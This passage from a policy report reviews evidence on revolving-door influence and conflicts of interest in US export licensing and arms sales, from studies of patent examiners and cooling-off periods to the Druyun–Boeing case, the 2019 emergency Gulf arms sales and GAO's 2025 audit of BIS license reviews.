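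Defense purchasing is a competition for money rather than a decision about risk, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about export licenses. The results are more useful for showing which connections matter. Lobbying and personal ties had clearer effects than donations, and the personal ties came from directors' past jobs and shared board seats, which campaign finance records would not show.

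### From tariffs to export licenses

The tariff studies compared approvals with stated criteria, but a license file also contains intelligence reports and the views of other departments. Even if BIS published the outcome of every application, researchers would need access to the files to tell a favor from a sound decision based on secret information.

Tariff exemptions and export licenses also offer different opportunities for favors. USTR granted exemptions to products, so anyone importing the same product could benefit, including the applicant's competitors. An export license names one exporter and one buyer, so it can be used to favor a company more precisely. However, the Defense, State and Energy departments can oppose a license and appeal, whereas USTR had the final decision on exemptions.

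Mistakes also do more harm in security reviews. A bad exemption loses some tariff revenue and lasts about a year unless USTR renews it, but a government can't easily recover chips that have reached a foreign army. Higher stakes could make officials more careful. In the cut-off model, a private gain worth 25 to the official raises the acceptable risk by 2.5 points when the harm from misuse would be 1,000. If the benefit of the sale and the harm from misuse were both ten times as large, the same gain would raise it by only 0.25 points. But the private gain may grow with the value of the sale, and if it were also ten times as large, the increase would again be 2.5 points.

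The donations in these studies went to campaigns, not to the officials who decided the requests. The results therefore concern party loyalty, which conflict-of-interest law doesn't cover and recusal can't remove, because every appointee of the same president shares it. An official might give more weight to a shareholding or a family contract, but would also risk prosecution in many such cases. A trade official who favored his party's donors without any agreement to do so would probably have broken no criminal law. The 3.94 points that Fotak and colleagues found could therefore overstate or understate the effect of personal wealth on a license decision.

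## Statistical studies of the revolving door

Unlike a campaign donation, which helps a party, a job offer benefits one official personally. Officials can hope for such an offer for years without breaking any law, so researchers have looked for signs that this hope affects their decisions.

### How many officials leave

Bolton and McCrain (2023), in *A foot out the door*, followed more than 15,000 federal officials from the George W. Bush and Obama administrations who must disclose their government posts if they later register as lobbyists. They found that 692 had registered, about 6.5% of those who left government. The share was about 19% at USTR, the trade office that decided the tariff exemptions. One of its agriculture directors left in 2014 to join the seed company Monsanto and registered as a lobbyist. Political appointees, former White House staff, and people with senior or technical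 jobs were the most likely to register.

Many former officials advise companies without registering. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) found that 52 defense contractors employed 2,435 former generals, senior executives, program managers and contracting officers in 2006, with 1,581 of them at seven companies, according to POGO's summary in *Revolving Door Needs Repair*. GAO estimated that at least 422 may have been working on contracts under their former office, and at least nine on contracts they had overseen themselves. The contractors had identified only 1,263 of the 2,435.

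Later tallies cover different groups, so they can't show whether the numbers have risen. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) found 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials at 14 contractors in 2019. POGO's *Brass Parachutes* found 645 cases in 2018 in which one of the top 20 contractors used former senior officials, officers, members of Congress or their staff as lobbyists, directors or executives. Nearly 90% of the cases involved registered lobbyists, and a lobbyist who worked for two contractors counts twice.

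The broadest study, *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025), traces the careers of 420,153 people in top jobs at 12,869 companies from 2000 to 2018. More than half of the companies had at least one such person who had worked for one of 187 federal agencies. When an agency's rules for a company became more restrictive by one standard deviation, the company hired between 10% and 29% more people who had recently left that agency. BIS has issued many new chip rules since October 2022, so demand for people who understand them has probably grown.

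### Contracts before and after a hire

A company that hires an official as a reward for favors should receive those favors before the hire, while a company that wants the official's knowledge or contacts should benefit afterwards. Emery and Faccio tested this by comparing a company's government contracts from its new executive's old agency with its contracts from other agencies in the same year, which accounts for the company's overall growth. They also accounted for changes in each agency's spending in each industry.

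After a company hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. There was no such increase when the person had left more than two years earlier. Companies therefore seem to benefit from current knowledge and contacts, which lose value with time.

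However, the chance of winning a contract was already 75% higher in the year before the hire. Emery and Faccio doubt that this reflects a quid pro quo. The increase wasn't tied to presidential appointees, who have the most power, and it was no larger before elections, when appointees have more reason to look for another job. A company may also hire an official to help carry out a contract it has just won. But less senior officials can shape contracts too, and the increase was about as large before the hire as after it, so some of the jobs could still have been rewards for contracts. Criminal cases, such as that of the Air Force official Darleen Druyun, prove that such deals happen but can't show how common they are.

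The new hires also cost the government money. Contracts signed after a company hired a former official were more than twice as likely to be renegotiated, and their price increases were 24% larger. These effects were concentrated in simple contracts, where companies can less easily blame unexpected costs. In a summary of the study, Emery and Faccio put the total cost at nearly $30 billion over the period. They suggest that a former official may know how to win a contract with a low bid and raise the price later.

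Former officials' expertise can harm the public even if nobody trades a favor. A former licensing officer, for instance, might know which details in an application make reviewers ask about the buyer's military ties, and help an exporter omit those details without lying.

### The price of a contact

To separate the value of contacts from that of knowledge, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24%, or about $177,000, according to *Brass Parachutes*. The lobbyist knew as much about policy as before, so clients had apparently been paying that 24% for access to the senator. The rest may have been for expertise or other contacts.

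Bolton and McCrain warn that estimates of this kind can mislead, because the people who become lobbyists aren't typical of those who leave government. The study also concerns senators, who all eventually leave, whereas an export control lawyer's former colleagues may include career staff who stay at BIS through several administrations. Those contacts could last much longer.

Investors also expect companies to gain from hiring former officials. Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) found that a financial company's shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced such a hire, and by 0.8% when the hire was a director or one of the top three executives. But according to Emery and Faccio, the same study found that the companies then became less risky, partly because they managed risk better. That benefits the public as well as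 shareholders.

### Leniency toward a future employer

Patent examiners, like licensing officers, decide applications one at a time. Many later join the law firms that file the applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, the law firms that filed them, and the examiners' later employers. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random among specialists in the same technology, so examiners couldn't choose easy cases from firms they liked. Overall, 63% of applications succeeded. Examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant a patent when the firm that filed the application later hired them. The lower figure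 adjusts for how generous each examiner was and how often each firm succeeded with other examiners.

There could be an innocent explanation. An examiner who happens to receive good applications from one firm might come to admire it and apply for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several tests that make this unlikely to be the whole story:

- Examiners were also about 5 points more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, even though those firms never hired them.
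- The extra leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring more examiners.
- Examiners who later left for law firms were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were also more likely to find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office were not.
- Other inventors' patents cited the patents granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had accepted weaker inventions.

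Together, these results are strong evidence that hope of a job influenced decisions, but they don't show that anyone made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding, or just a habit of being kind to possible employers, would produce the same pattern.

The revolving door could affect export licenses less than it affects patents, because several departments review license applications, whereas supervisors at the patent office mostly approve junior examiners' decisions without much scrutiny.

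### Why other studies find stricter officials

Several studies of financial regulators seem to contradict the patent study. According to *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), Lucca and colleagues found that more staff moved between bank regulators and the private sector when enforcement was intense. This would be expected if banks hire people for their knowledge of the rules. But PBS, reporting on the same research, notes that these moves also follow the business cycle, so a busy period for banks could affect both hiring and enforcement.

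At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, deHaan and colleagues found that law firms defending companies against the agency hired its tougher lawyers. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) covers the heads of 50 federal agencies from 2000 to 2022. Those who had private-sector jobs both before and after leading an agency issued more rules, oversaw more complex ones and enforced them more strictly than other agency heads. The greater complexity of their rules also fits the "schooling" theory.

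Separating an official's general strictness from the official's treatment of one future employer resolves most of the disagreement. Emery and Faccio describe Kempf's study of 245 analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investment banks generally hired the more accurate analysts, but an analyst who had been lenient toward a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. Law scholars writing on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog similarly argue that the revolving door isn't a single practice.

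| Officials or analysts | What the researchers looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | Decisions on future employers' applications, compared with others | More lenient toward future employers |
| Moody's analysts (Kempf) | Accuracy overall, and leniency toward one bank | Both helped analysts get jobs |
| SEC lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | Toughness overall | Defense firms hired the tougher lawyers |
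| Agency heads (Duchin and colleagues) | Rules and enforcement across the whole agency | Stricter if they also had private-sector careers |
| State insurance commissioners (Tenekedjieva) | Financial oversight before joining the industry | More lenient |

The insurance commissioners fit the pattern less neatly, because Tenekedjieva found that their oversight was lenient more generally. Emery and Faccio report that 38% of these commissioners joined the insurance industry when their terms ended, so the commissioners may have had a good idea of who their next employer would be.

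An export control agency's overall record is weak evidence of whether its officials favor particular exporters. An official could refuse many licenses, build a reputation for rigor, and still be lenient with one exporter that seemed likely to offer a job. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare the same official's decisions on different exporters.

### Officials who come from industry

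Firms can also gain when one of their employees joins the government. Lee and You's *Bureaucratic Revolving Doors and Interest Group Participation in Policymaking* traced the earlier careers of all USTR officials from 1997 to 2017. When a firm's former employee joined the office, the firm spent less on lobbying and took part in fewer USTR advisory committees. The drop was greater when the new official had a law degree, a higher starting salary, or a job dealing with industry or legal questions.

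Lee and You think these firms had less need to lobby because someone inside USTR already understood their business. That knowledge helps with routine policy details and needn't involve any favor. Firms might also lobby less because they expect special treatment. The study can't separate the two explanations because it measured the firms' behavior, not USTR's decisions.

Spending on lobbying is a poor measure of influence. A study that compares companies that lobby with companies that don't will treat a firm that has a friend in the agency but doesn't lobby as having no influence. If that firm also gets good results, the study will underestimate the effect of influence.

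The evidence on decisions is thin and inconsistent. Emery and Faccio cite two studies of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting. Gormley (1979) found that commissioners who had worked in the industry were more likely to vote in its favor, while Cohen (1986) found that their background made little difference. Results on tariff exemptions also conflict. Cen and colleagues found that companies employing former federal officials won exemptions disproportionately often, but Fotak and colleagues found no advantage for companies whose directors had worked for the federal government. This may be partly because the two studies counted different jobs. A former trade official in a company's customs department could be more useful than one on its board.

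### Whether cooling-off periods work

A cooling-off period should make a future job less valuable and so give officials less reason to please possible employers. For many federal employees, the one-year ban on lobbying their old agency applies only if their basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used this threshold to study how much officials care about their next job. They collected about 22 million annual pay records for federal employees from 2004 to 2021. If nobody minded the ban, salaries should be spread smoothly around the threshold. At 33 of the 166 agencies, more people than expected earned just below it. About half of the staff at those agencies whose pay would otherwise have been slightly above the threshold stayed below it, and some gave up as much as $6,400 a year to do so.

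Promotion bottlenecks don't seem to explain why salaries cluster just below the threshold. When the researchers repeated the test with a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed the same pattern. SEC staff were exempt from the ban until 2014, and their salaries began to cluster below the threshold only when the exemption was ending. People just below the threshold were also more likely to leave government, and those who left were more than twice as likely as average to become lobbyists.

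Such clustering appeared at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a statistics agency in the Commerce Department, but not at the Energy Department, which reviews export licenses alongside BIS.

The evidence that the ban makes officials stricter is weaker. After 2014, SEC lawyers paid just above the threshold brought more enforcement cases than those paid just below it, which suggests that losing easy access to private jobs made them tougher. But the comparison includes only 609 lawyers, and by then 94% of the lawyers' yearly records in the sample were below the threshold. Lawyers who accepted higher pay despite the ban may also have been those who planned to stay and would have been tough anyway.

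The researchers also built a mathematical model to predict the effects of other policies. The table shows the estimated changes compared with the current one-year ban.

| Policy | Leniency | People willing to work for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| No ban | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Double the cost to officials of being lenient, through closer monitoring | −50.2% | −4.1% |

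The model predicts that a longer ban would have little effect because officials can avoid it by keeping their pay low. Its results seem to support monitoring, but the researchers assumed that the cost of leniency rises with the square of leniency, so doubling the cost cuts leniency roughly in half almost automatically. The model also doesn't cover what it would take to double the cost. Its other results are sensitive too. For example, the business school Drexel LeBow reports estimates from the same research in which removing all restrictions raises leniency by almost 3%.

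Congress has a similar pay threshold, and its staff have avoided it in the same way. A 2007 law banned better-paid congressional staff from lobbying their former colleagues for a year. According to the political science site Poliscidata, staff then moved disproportionately into jobs paying less than the threshold. Those who did were more likely to become lobbyists and earned more when they started lobbying. Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman found that the law reduced the share of covered staff who became lobbyists but increased demand for staff who weren't covered.

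American states offer another comparison because their rules differ. Kalmenovitz and colleagues summarize two such studies. Strickland (2020) found that longer cooling-off periods for state legislators didn't significantly reduce the number who became lobbyists. Law and Long (2012) found that restricting the later jobs of commissioners who regulate electricity prices lowered prices for industrial customers for a while, but had no effect on prices for homes or shops. Tenekedjieva's study of insurance commissioners gives more support to restrictions, since oversight was stricter in states that limited moves to the industry.

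Agencies can also lose good staff because of these restrictions. Law and Long found that commissioners under the restrictions served shorter terms and had trouble finding private jobs, which may mean that the posts had attracted weaker candidates. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that their results alone don't justify a cooling-off period for patent examiners, because a cooling-off period could discourage talented people from joining and the hope of a good job later may make examiners work harder. The model's estimate of 0.13% fewer recruits applies to a ban that people can avoid, and a ban without that loophole would probably deter more people.

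### Careers into and out of BIS

In *Corporate Capture at Commerce*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Everson and Pasternak (2026) reviewed 112 financial disclosures. They say that 30 of President Trump's senior appointees at the Commerce Department have significant conflicts of interest. The total is a poor guide to conflicts in export licensing because it covers the whole department. For example, it includes a former life insurance lobbyist who now oversees the Census Bureau.

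One of the 30 is Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. He joined the law firm WilmerHale in 2011, ran a trade enforcement office at Commerce from 2019 to January 2021, and then returned to the firm as a partner. He took over BIS in March 2025. Everson and Pasternak report that he represented more than 50 clients at the firm, including Boeing, Cisco, Honeywell and Meta. He also represented Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which administers that country's export controls. His client list is not evidence that he has favored any of them, and export control officials have often practiced trade law.

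Kessler was supposed to stay out of a license application from anyone he had advised in the previous year, unless an ethics official authorized him to take part. This restriction, from the federal impartiality regulation, did not cover clients he had stopped advising more than a year before he took office in March 2025, and it ended for all the others by March 2026. It applies mainly to cases with specific parties, so it usually wouldn't cover a general rule on chip exports, even if a former client stood to gain. The ethics pledge that Trump revoked in January 2025 had extended the period to two years.

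No experiment has measured how long a lawyer keeps seeing matters from a former client's side. In the valuation experiments, advisers became biased after less than a day on one side, while Kessler may have worked for some clients for years. Bias from work that long could outlast a one-year restriction, although a lawyer who has worked for 50 clients with different interests may be less attached to any one of them.

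Law firms and consultancies that advise exporters are likely employers for the senior career staff who have been leaving BIS. The studies of contracts suggest that a former official's knowledge is most valuable in the first two years after leaving. The one-year ban on contacting the agency doesn't apply to most career staff, because the top basic salary on the General Schedule, the federal government's main pay scale, is more than $20,000 below the ban's salary threshold. A licensing officer on that scale can join a consultancy and immediately contact former colleagues about a new client's application, unless the officer handled or was responsible for that case at BIS.

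None of these studies measured export license decisions, so they don't show whether BIS officials treat future employers or former clients differently. A study modeled on the patent study could test this. It would require matching each application with the exporter, any law firm or consultancy that helped, the officials who reviewed it, and those officials' earlier and later employers. If the gap were as large as the one in the patent study, a few hundred decisions involving future employers would probably be enough to detect it. AI chips alone may produce too few cases, but BIS decides tens of thousands of applications a year for all kinds of goods. Government auditors could do such a study because they can obtain the confidential files.

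## Audits and investigations of arms sales and export licensing

Auditors who obtain confidential files can also question the officials who wrote them. But audits usually begin because someone has complained or a journalist has found something odd, so the cases they examine aren't typical. An audit can prove that officials skipped a step in those cases, but not how often they skip it elsewhere. Motive is harder to prove than broken procedure. If a file contains no assessment of the buyer, the official may have been overworked, careless or hoping for a job, and the file won't show which.

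### Darleen Druyun and Boeing

The clearest proven case of a private interest changing government decisions comes from weapons purchases, not exports. Darleen Druyun was the US Air Force's top career procurement official from 1993 to 2002, according to Air Force Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2004). Boeing's chief financial officer, Michael Sears, discussed a job with her in autumn 2002, while she was still handling the company's contracts. She joined Boeing in early 2003. FlightGlobal's *Architect of air refuelling deal to admit conspiracy charge* reports that Boeing fired them both that November because Sears had approached her before she left the Air Force.

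In April 2004 Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiring to break section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, by negotiating the job. She insisted that her offense was a technicality and that she had protected the government's interests in every contract. According to HeraldNet's *Tanker figure sentenced*, she then failed a lie-detector test, conceded that Boeing had benefited, and admitted altering her journals to support her earlier story. Government Executive's *Path to Perdition* (2004) describes her admissions about individual deals.

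| Year | Boeing's business | What Druyun admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $4 billion contract for new electronics on C-130 transport planes | Boeing might not have been the best choice, but she felt she owed the company |
| 2002 | Late work on NATO's radar planes | She let Boeing settle for $100 million, which she later thought too little |
| 2002 | Proposed $23 billion lease of refueling tankers | She agreed to a price she thought too high, as a "parting gift", and gave Boeing a European rival's pricing data |

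Boeing won the C-130 contract about a year before the job talks that led to Druyun's conviction. Her private interest in Boeing predated those talks because the company already employed her daughter and son-in-law, and she named their jobs as one reason for accepting the low settlement. Section 208 doesn't cover adult children, so her daughter's job alone would not have barred her from handling Boeing's business. Her sense of debt resembles what the students in the gift experiments described, although she had far more to gain than they did.

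Druyun received nine months in prison, seven months in a halfway house and a $5,000 fine. Sears received four months and a $250,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle this case and a separate one over its use of competitors' information to win rocket launch contracts. The settlement amount doesn't measure the harm Druyun did. Even after she confessed, nobody knew what price an impartial negotiator would have reached, and the Justice Department said that her admissions were "insufficient to establish any direct or specific loss".

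The contract files alone had not exposed her. An auditor with only the documents would have found altered journals and a plausible explanation for each price. When she moved to Boeing, the watchdog group POGO called it the worst revolving-door case in recent memory, but few people took notice. Proof of her motive came from criminal investigators, who could threaten prison and test her account with a lie detector. The Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty* (2004) reports that she gave investigators false information in two interviews, one of them after her plea.

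Trimble reported that the Pentagon's inspector general went on to examine 15 contract awards from her tenure, including one to Boeing's rival Lockheed Martin. These were only suspicions, and investigators who start with a convicted official will naturally judge her decisions more harshly than anyone else's.

Cases like Druyun's seldom reach court. In the 2003 fiscal year, the Justice Department prosecuted nearly 23,000 cases of white-collar crime or official corruption. Only 12 involved the revolving door, and two of those led to convictions, according to POGO's *The Politics of Contracting*. Such deals may be rare, or they may be hard to prove. Had Druyun's original plea stood, she would have seemed only to have filled in her paperwork too late, which suggests that some convictions for technical breaches conceal worse conduct.

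Her position was also unusual because she could set prices and settle disputes on the government's behalf. Several other departments oversee an export licensing officer's work, so her case provides little evidence about how well such shared review would have stopped her.

### The 2019 emergency arms sales

The emergency sales of May 2019 consisted of 22 deals worth about $8.1 billion, nearly all for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and went ahead despite the Senate's votes against them. Members of Congress had placed informal holds on 15 of the deals, mainly because airstrikes by the Saudi-led coalition were killing civilians in Yemen, and six had been waiting for more than a year. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified that threats from Iran amounted to an emergency. Presidents had used the emergency power three times before, in 1979, 1984 and 1990.

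House Democrats asked the State Department's Office of Inspector General to investigate. Its *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) drew on 46 interviews and classified files. The department redacted parts of the public version, but Eliot Engel (2020), the Democrat who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent its members the unredacted text, which shows what the department removed.

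| Date in 2019 | What happened | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | 16 Saudi and Emirati arms sales were on hold | Shown |
| April 3 | Staff proposed the emergency power after Pompeo asked for ways to proceed with the sales | Event blacked out |
| May 4 | Pompeo asked two bureaus to complete the certification by May 24 | Event blacked out |
| May 21 | Pompeo briefed Congress on threats from Iran | Shown |
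| May 23 | Pompeo approved the certification | Shown |
| May 24 | The department notified Congress | Shown |

Seven weeks before Pompeo declared an emergency, staff had suggested doing so in response to a request for ways to move the blocked sales. This timing supports the critics who called the emergency a pretext. Department officials told the inspector general that the final decision coincided with increased threat activity related to Iran, and the public version of the inspector general's report includes that explanation. Both accounts can be true, because the department may already have been looking for a reason to act when the threat activity increased.

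The department also hid how little had arrived. At the time of the inspector general's review in late 2019, the buyers had received full delivery in only 4 of the 22 cases. Of the $3.9 billion in sales that ran through the Pentagon, only $20 million was under way. The department replied that the most critical deliveries had followed almost immediately, and that the certification itself signaled American resolve to Iran, China and Russia.

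The inspector general concluded that Pompeo had followed the law, but chose not to judge whether there had been an emergency, a term the law doesn't define. The finding therefore establishes only that Pompeo sent Congress the right documents. Pompeo called the report a full vindication, but Good Morning America disputed that description.

The inspector general also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians from the guided bombs in the package, or done enough to reduce it. The department disagreed that the law required it to do more, and pointed to a training program meant to help buyers avoid civilian deaths. The evidence for the inspector general's finding is in a classified annex, and the department withheld parts of the annex from Congress.

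The investigators also found that since January 2017 the department had approved 4,221 arms transfers involving Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that were too small to require notice to Congress. They were worth about $11.2 billion in total, more than the whole emergency package, and some included parts for the same kinds of bombs that members of Congress were blocking. This was legal, and the department argued that informal holds had never bound it. Studies of influence that rely on congressional votes and notifications will therefore miss a large part of the trade.

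### Pressure on the investigators

Trump removed Inspector General Steve Linick in May 2020, before Linick's office had finished the report. Engel and other Democrats linked the firing to this investigation. Pompeo denied that it was retaliation. Linick's acting successor recused himself, and the deputy inspector general, Diana Shaw, completed the work. Pompeo sent a written statement instead of sitting for an interview, citing his travel schedule.

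Records described in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Engel Releases Records Showing State Department's Attempt to Hide Facts* (2020) show that R. Clarke Cooper, the State Department's assistant secretary in charge of arms sales, suggested that the investigators consider removing the whole section on civilian casualties from the unclassified report so that they could finish and publish it. The investigators kept a short version. The department based its redactions on possible executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal advice confidential. Shaw wrote that her office could not overrule such a claim and had to rely on the department's good faith.

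An inspector general works inside the department under review, which controls what the public may read. The president can also remove an inspector general whose inquiry embarrasses the government. A critical finding is more credible because it was made despite these pressures, but they also make the absence of a finding less reassuring.

### A former Raytheon lobbyist

Many of the bombs came from Raytheon, and Charles Faulkner, a State Department official who advised on the sales, had worked from 2012 to 2016 for a lobbying firm that represented the company. *Democrats to Scrutinize Ex-Lobbyist's Role in Trump's Arms Sales to Gulf Nations* (2019), a news article reposted by the office of Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, describes his past. Faulkner joined the department's office for relations with Congress in June 2017 and was running it in the autumn of 2018, when it advised Pompeo to certify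 that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were doing enough to protect civilians in Yemen. Pompeo made the certification, although, according to current and former officials, every office in the department with expertise on the matter opposed that advice.

Faulkner had signed an ethics pledge not to take part in matters involving specific parties that were closely related to his former employer or clients. In July 2020 he testified to congressional staff. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Excerpts from Joint Transcribed Interview* (2020) contains the parts of his testimony that the committee's Democrats chose to publish. He said that a colleague had told him about the emergency power in April 2019. He also attended a meeting of senior officials about the stalled sales and contributed to the memo of options that followed, mainly by describing the concerns of members of Congress.

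Faulkner said that he had discussed his duties with the department's ethics lawyers, had no part in choosing contractors, and only passed information between the department and Congress. He said that in retrospect he had been "a bit careless" and would have liked clearer advice on what he could do. He also testified that he had feared bypassing Congress would damage the department's relations with it, which doesn't fit the view that he was using any available means to push a sale for the client he had once lobbied for.

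Faulkner probably did not change the decision on the emergency. Trump had spoken publicly of the importance of arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and Pompeo had told his staff to find a way to complete them. Someone familiar with the discussions called it "ridiculous" to suggest that a mid-level official had pushed Pompeo to act. Faulkner left the job on May 10, two weeks before the announcement, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the department had forced him out.

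The 2018 certification is a harder case, because his office's advice contradicted the specialists' advice. But that office's job is to get the department's business through Congress, so it might have given the same advice under anyone, and Pompeo may have wanted to certify regardless of what his staff told him.

Democratic lawmakers asked the inspector general to investigate Faulkner's role in 2019 and again in June 2020, according to the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2020). The objectives of the review published two months later covered the emergency process, the protection of civilians, and the smaller sales, but not conflicts of interest. The report is therefore not evidence that Faulkner kept or broke his pledge.

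### The rules on drone exports

Manufacturers can gain more from changing a rule than from winning a single sale. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary agreement among 35 countries to limit exports of missiles and drones. Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports in its strictest category, which covers missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. In 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would consider exports of drones in this category case by case if they flew slower than 800 kilometers an hour. Other members had rejected a similar American proposal in 2018.

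POGO's *In Victory for Lobbyists, Trump Administration Loosens Drone Export Rules* traces the industry's campaign against export limits back to 2012, when Northrop Grumman complained that they were hurting American firms without making anyone safer. General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper drones, spent at least $270,000 on lobbying about the export guidelines from April to June 2020, about a fifth of its lobbying budget. The United Arab Emirates, which wanted to buy such drones, hired a lobbying firm that also worked for General Atomics.

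The Emirates also paid for research. Leaked emails show that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that a study of the agreement would cost $250,000 and sent a draft to the Emirati ambassador. He wrote that the study would "help push the debate in the right direction". The think tank says that the Emirates had no influence on the report and that it keeps sole editorial control of its work.

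Christopher Ford, the State Department official who presented the change, called it "a careful and a balanced approach". Supporters could also note that China was selling drones to countries that Washington had turned down. POGO names no official who stood to gain personally. Its evidence comes from lobbying filings and leaked emails, not from the files of the officials who made the decision.

Companies lobbied for eight years before the rule changed under an administration that had made arms exports a priority. This timing suggests that who held office mattered at least as much as the lobbying, which fits the theory of selection better than the theory of payment. Lobbying may still have supplied the arguments and kept officials considering the question until that administration took office.

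BIS's H200 rule of January 2026 made the same kind of change. Both changes replace a near-ban with case-by-case decisions, so officials decide more marginal cases, where a private interest can sway the outcome.

### Contractors and sales to Israel

In 2024 ProPublica used internal emails, cables and interviews to describe how the State Department approved arms for Israel during the war in Gaza. Most of its account concerns a policy dispute in which political appointees overruled department specialists who argued that the law required the United States to withhold some weapons. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told staff that Israel had a right to defend itself and to make sure the attacks of October 7, 2023 never happened again. His reasons were public, and nothing in ProPublica's account ties them to a private interest.

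Contractors also put pressure on lower-level officials. Three officials who worked on military assistance said companies often called or emailed about pending sales. A former official who handled the department's relations with Congress from 2001 to 2005 said companies never bribed or threatened him but kept asking when he would sign off. At least six senior officials from the bureau that reviews arms sales had recently moved to lobbying firms or military contractors. The department told ProPublica that arms transfers are "not influenced by a particular company".

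In February 2018 Tom Kelly, a Raytheon vice president and former senior official in the bureau, emailed his former subordinate Josh Paul to propose a meeting to "talk through strategy" for a sale of Raytheon's guided weapons to Saudi Arabia. Paul replied that the law restricted officials from coordinating with outside groups on how to get a sale through Congress. He added that the likely obstacles were obvious, alluding to reports of civilian deaths in Yemen. Kelly dropped the matter, and the department later approved the sale. Kelly and Raytheon did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

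Paul's refusal is evidence that a former colleague's request doesn't always work. But such exchanges usually stay private, and an official who had agreed to the meeting would have had less reason to put it in writing. The surviving record may therefore make officials look more careful than they are.

In December 2023, staff in the bureau received wine from the Israeli embassy, with personal letters. ProPublica described cases of wine, while Israel said that it routinely sends individual bottles to many of its contacts. The department said that its employees may accept foreign gifts below a certain value, and called it insulting to question their loyalty. The gift experiments give some reason to doubt that small gifts are harmless, but the wine is unlikely to explain the approvals, because the president and secretary of state wanted them and staff had already spent months working late on their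 superiors' orders to process Israel's requests.

### BIS licensing in 2025

The audit most relevant to AI chips is GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), which examined how BIS reviews license applications with the Defense, Energy and State departments. GAO interviewed officials at all four agencies and read their procedures, but it didn't look for conflicts of interest.

BIS processed 24,782 license applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, while funded positions in the division that reviews them rose only from 217 in 2013 to 218 in 2024. Applications per position rose from about 114 to about 174, though the division also writes regulations. BIS had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported in 2026 that the war in Iran had also diverted top officials from chip exports.

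GAO found that the reviewing departments lacked ready access to relevant information. BIS writes reports on how risky a foreign buyer appears to be, but stores them on a classified website that few people in the other departments can open. Energy officials said they didn't always know a report existed. Some reviewers had recommended denying an application simply to start the dispute procedure, in which BIS has to share more of what it knows.

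In Laffont and Tirole's model, a supervisor withholds evidence from the people in charge only in return for a private reward. Here, incompatible computer systems were enough to keep evidence from reviewers. The effect on a review could still be the same, because a Defense analyst who never sees the report can't object to the buyer. The tactical denials also complicate research. Anyone who assumes that a recommendation to deny means the reviewer thought the sale dangerous will overcount dangerous sales.

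Defense officials also said that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee, which settles disputes between departments, had agreed on those conditions. The officials found the seven licenses by accident while looking up old cases as precedents for new ones.

BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven, and said it had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two. It said that in three cases the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made, and in two they concerned goods or uses that weren't part of the sale. BIS relied on a memo it had sent the other departments in 2014. Defense officials said the leaders of both agencies agreed that the memo didn't let BIS act alone, and GAO found that it had caused confusion. In 2023 BIS agreed to send such disagreements back for discussion. GAO doubted this would solve the problem, because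 BIS had removed the seven sets of conditions after that stage.

BIS's explanation is plausible, and redundant conditions do no good. But for an official who wanted to help an exporter, removing a condition would be safer than overruling an objection. Everyone would remember agreeing to the license, and it would count as an approval in a study of approval rates with or without the condition. Only someone who compared the agreed terms with the final license would notice the change.

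Seven licenses are also too few, and too selectively chosen, to show how common the practice was. If auditors instead checked 300 licenses drawn at random and found no removed conditions, they could be about 95% confident that BIS had removed them from no more than 1% of all licenses. If they found some, they could compare the exporters that benefited with the employment histories and shareholdings of the officials responsible. This would not prove motive in any single case, but unlike a list of complaints, it could show whether removals favored companies with connections to those officials.

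Other audits have found similar weaknesses in supervision. In February 2025, GAO urged Commerce to address staffing gaps and potentially conflicting duties among the people who check where exported firearms end up. Commerce's inspector general also reported on the risk of unauthorized technology releases to China. The inspector general repeated an earlier recommendation about companies' internal controls and gave BIS 60 days to respond with a plan, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

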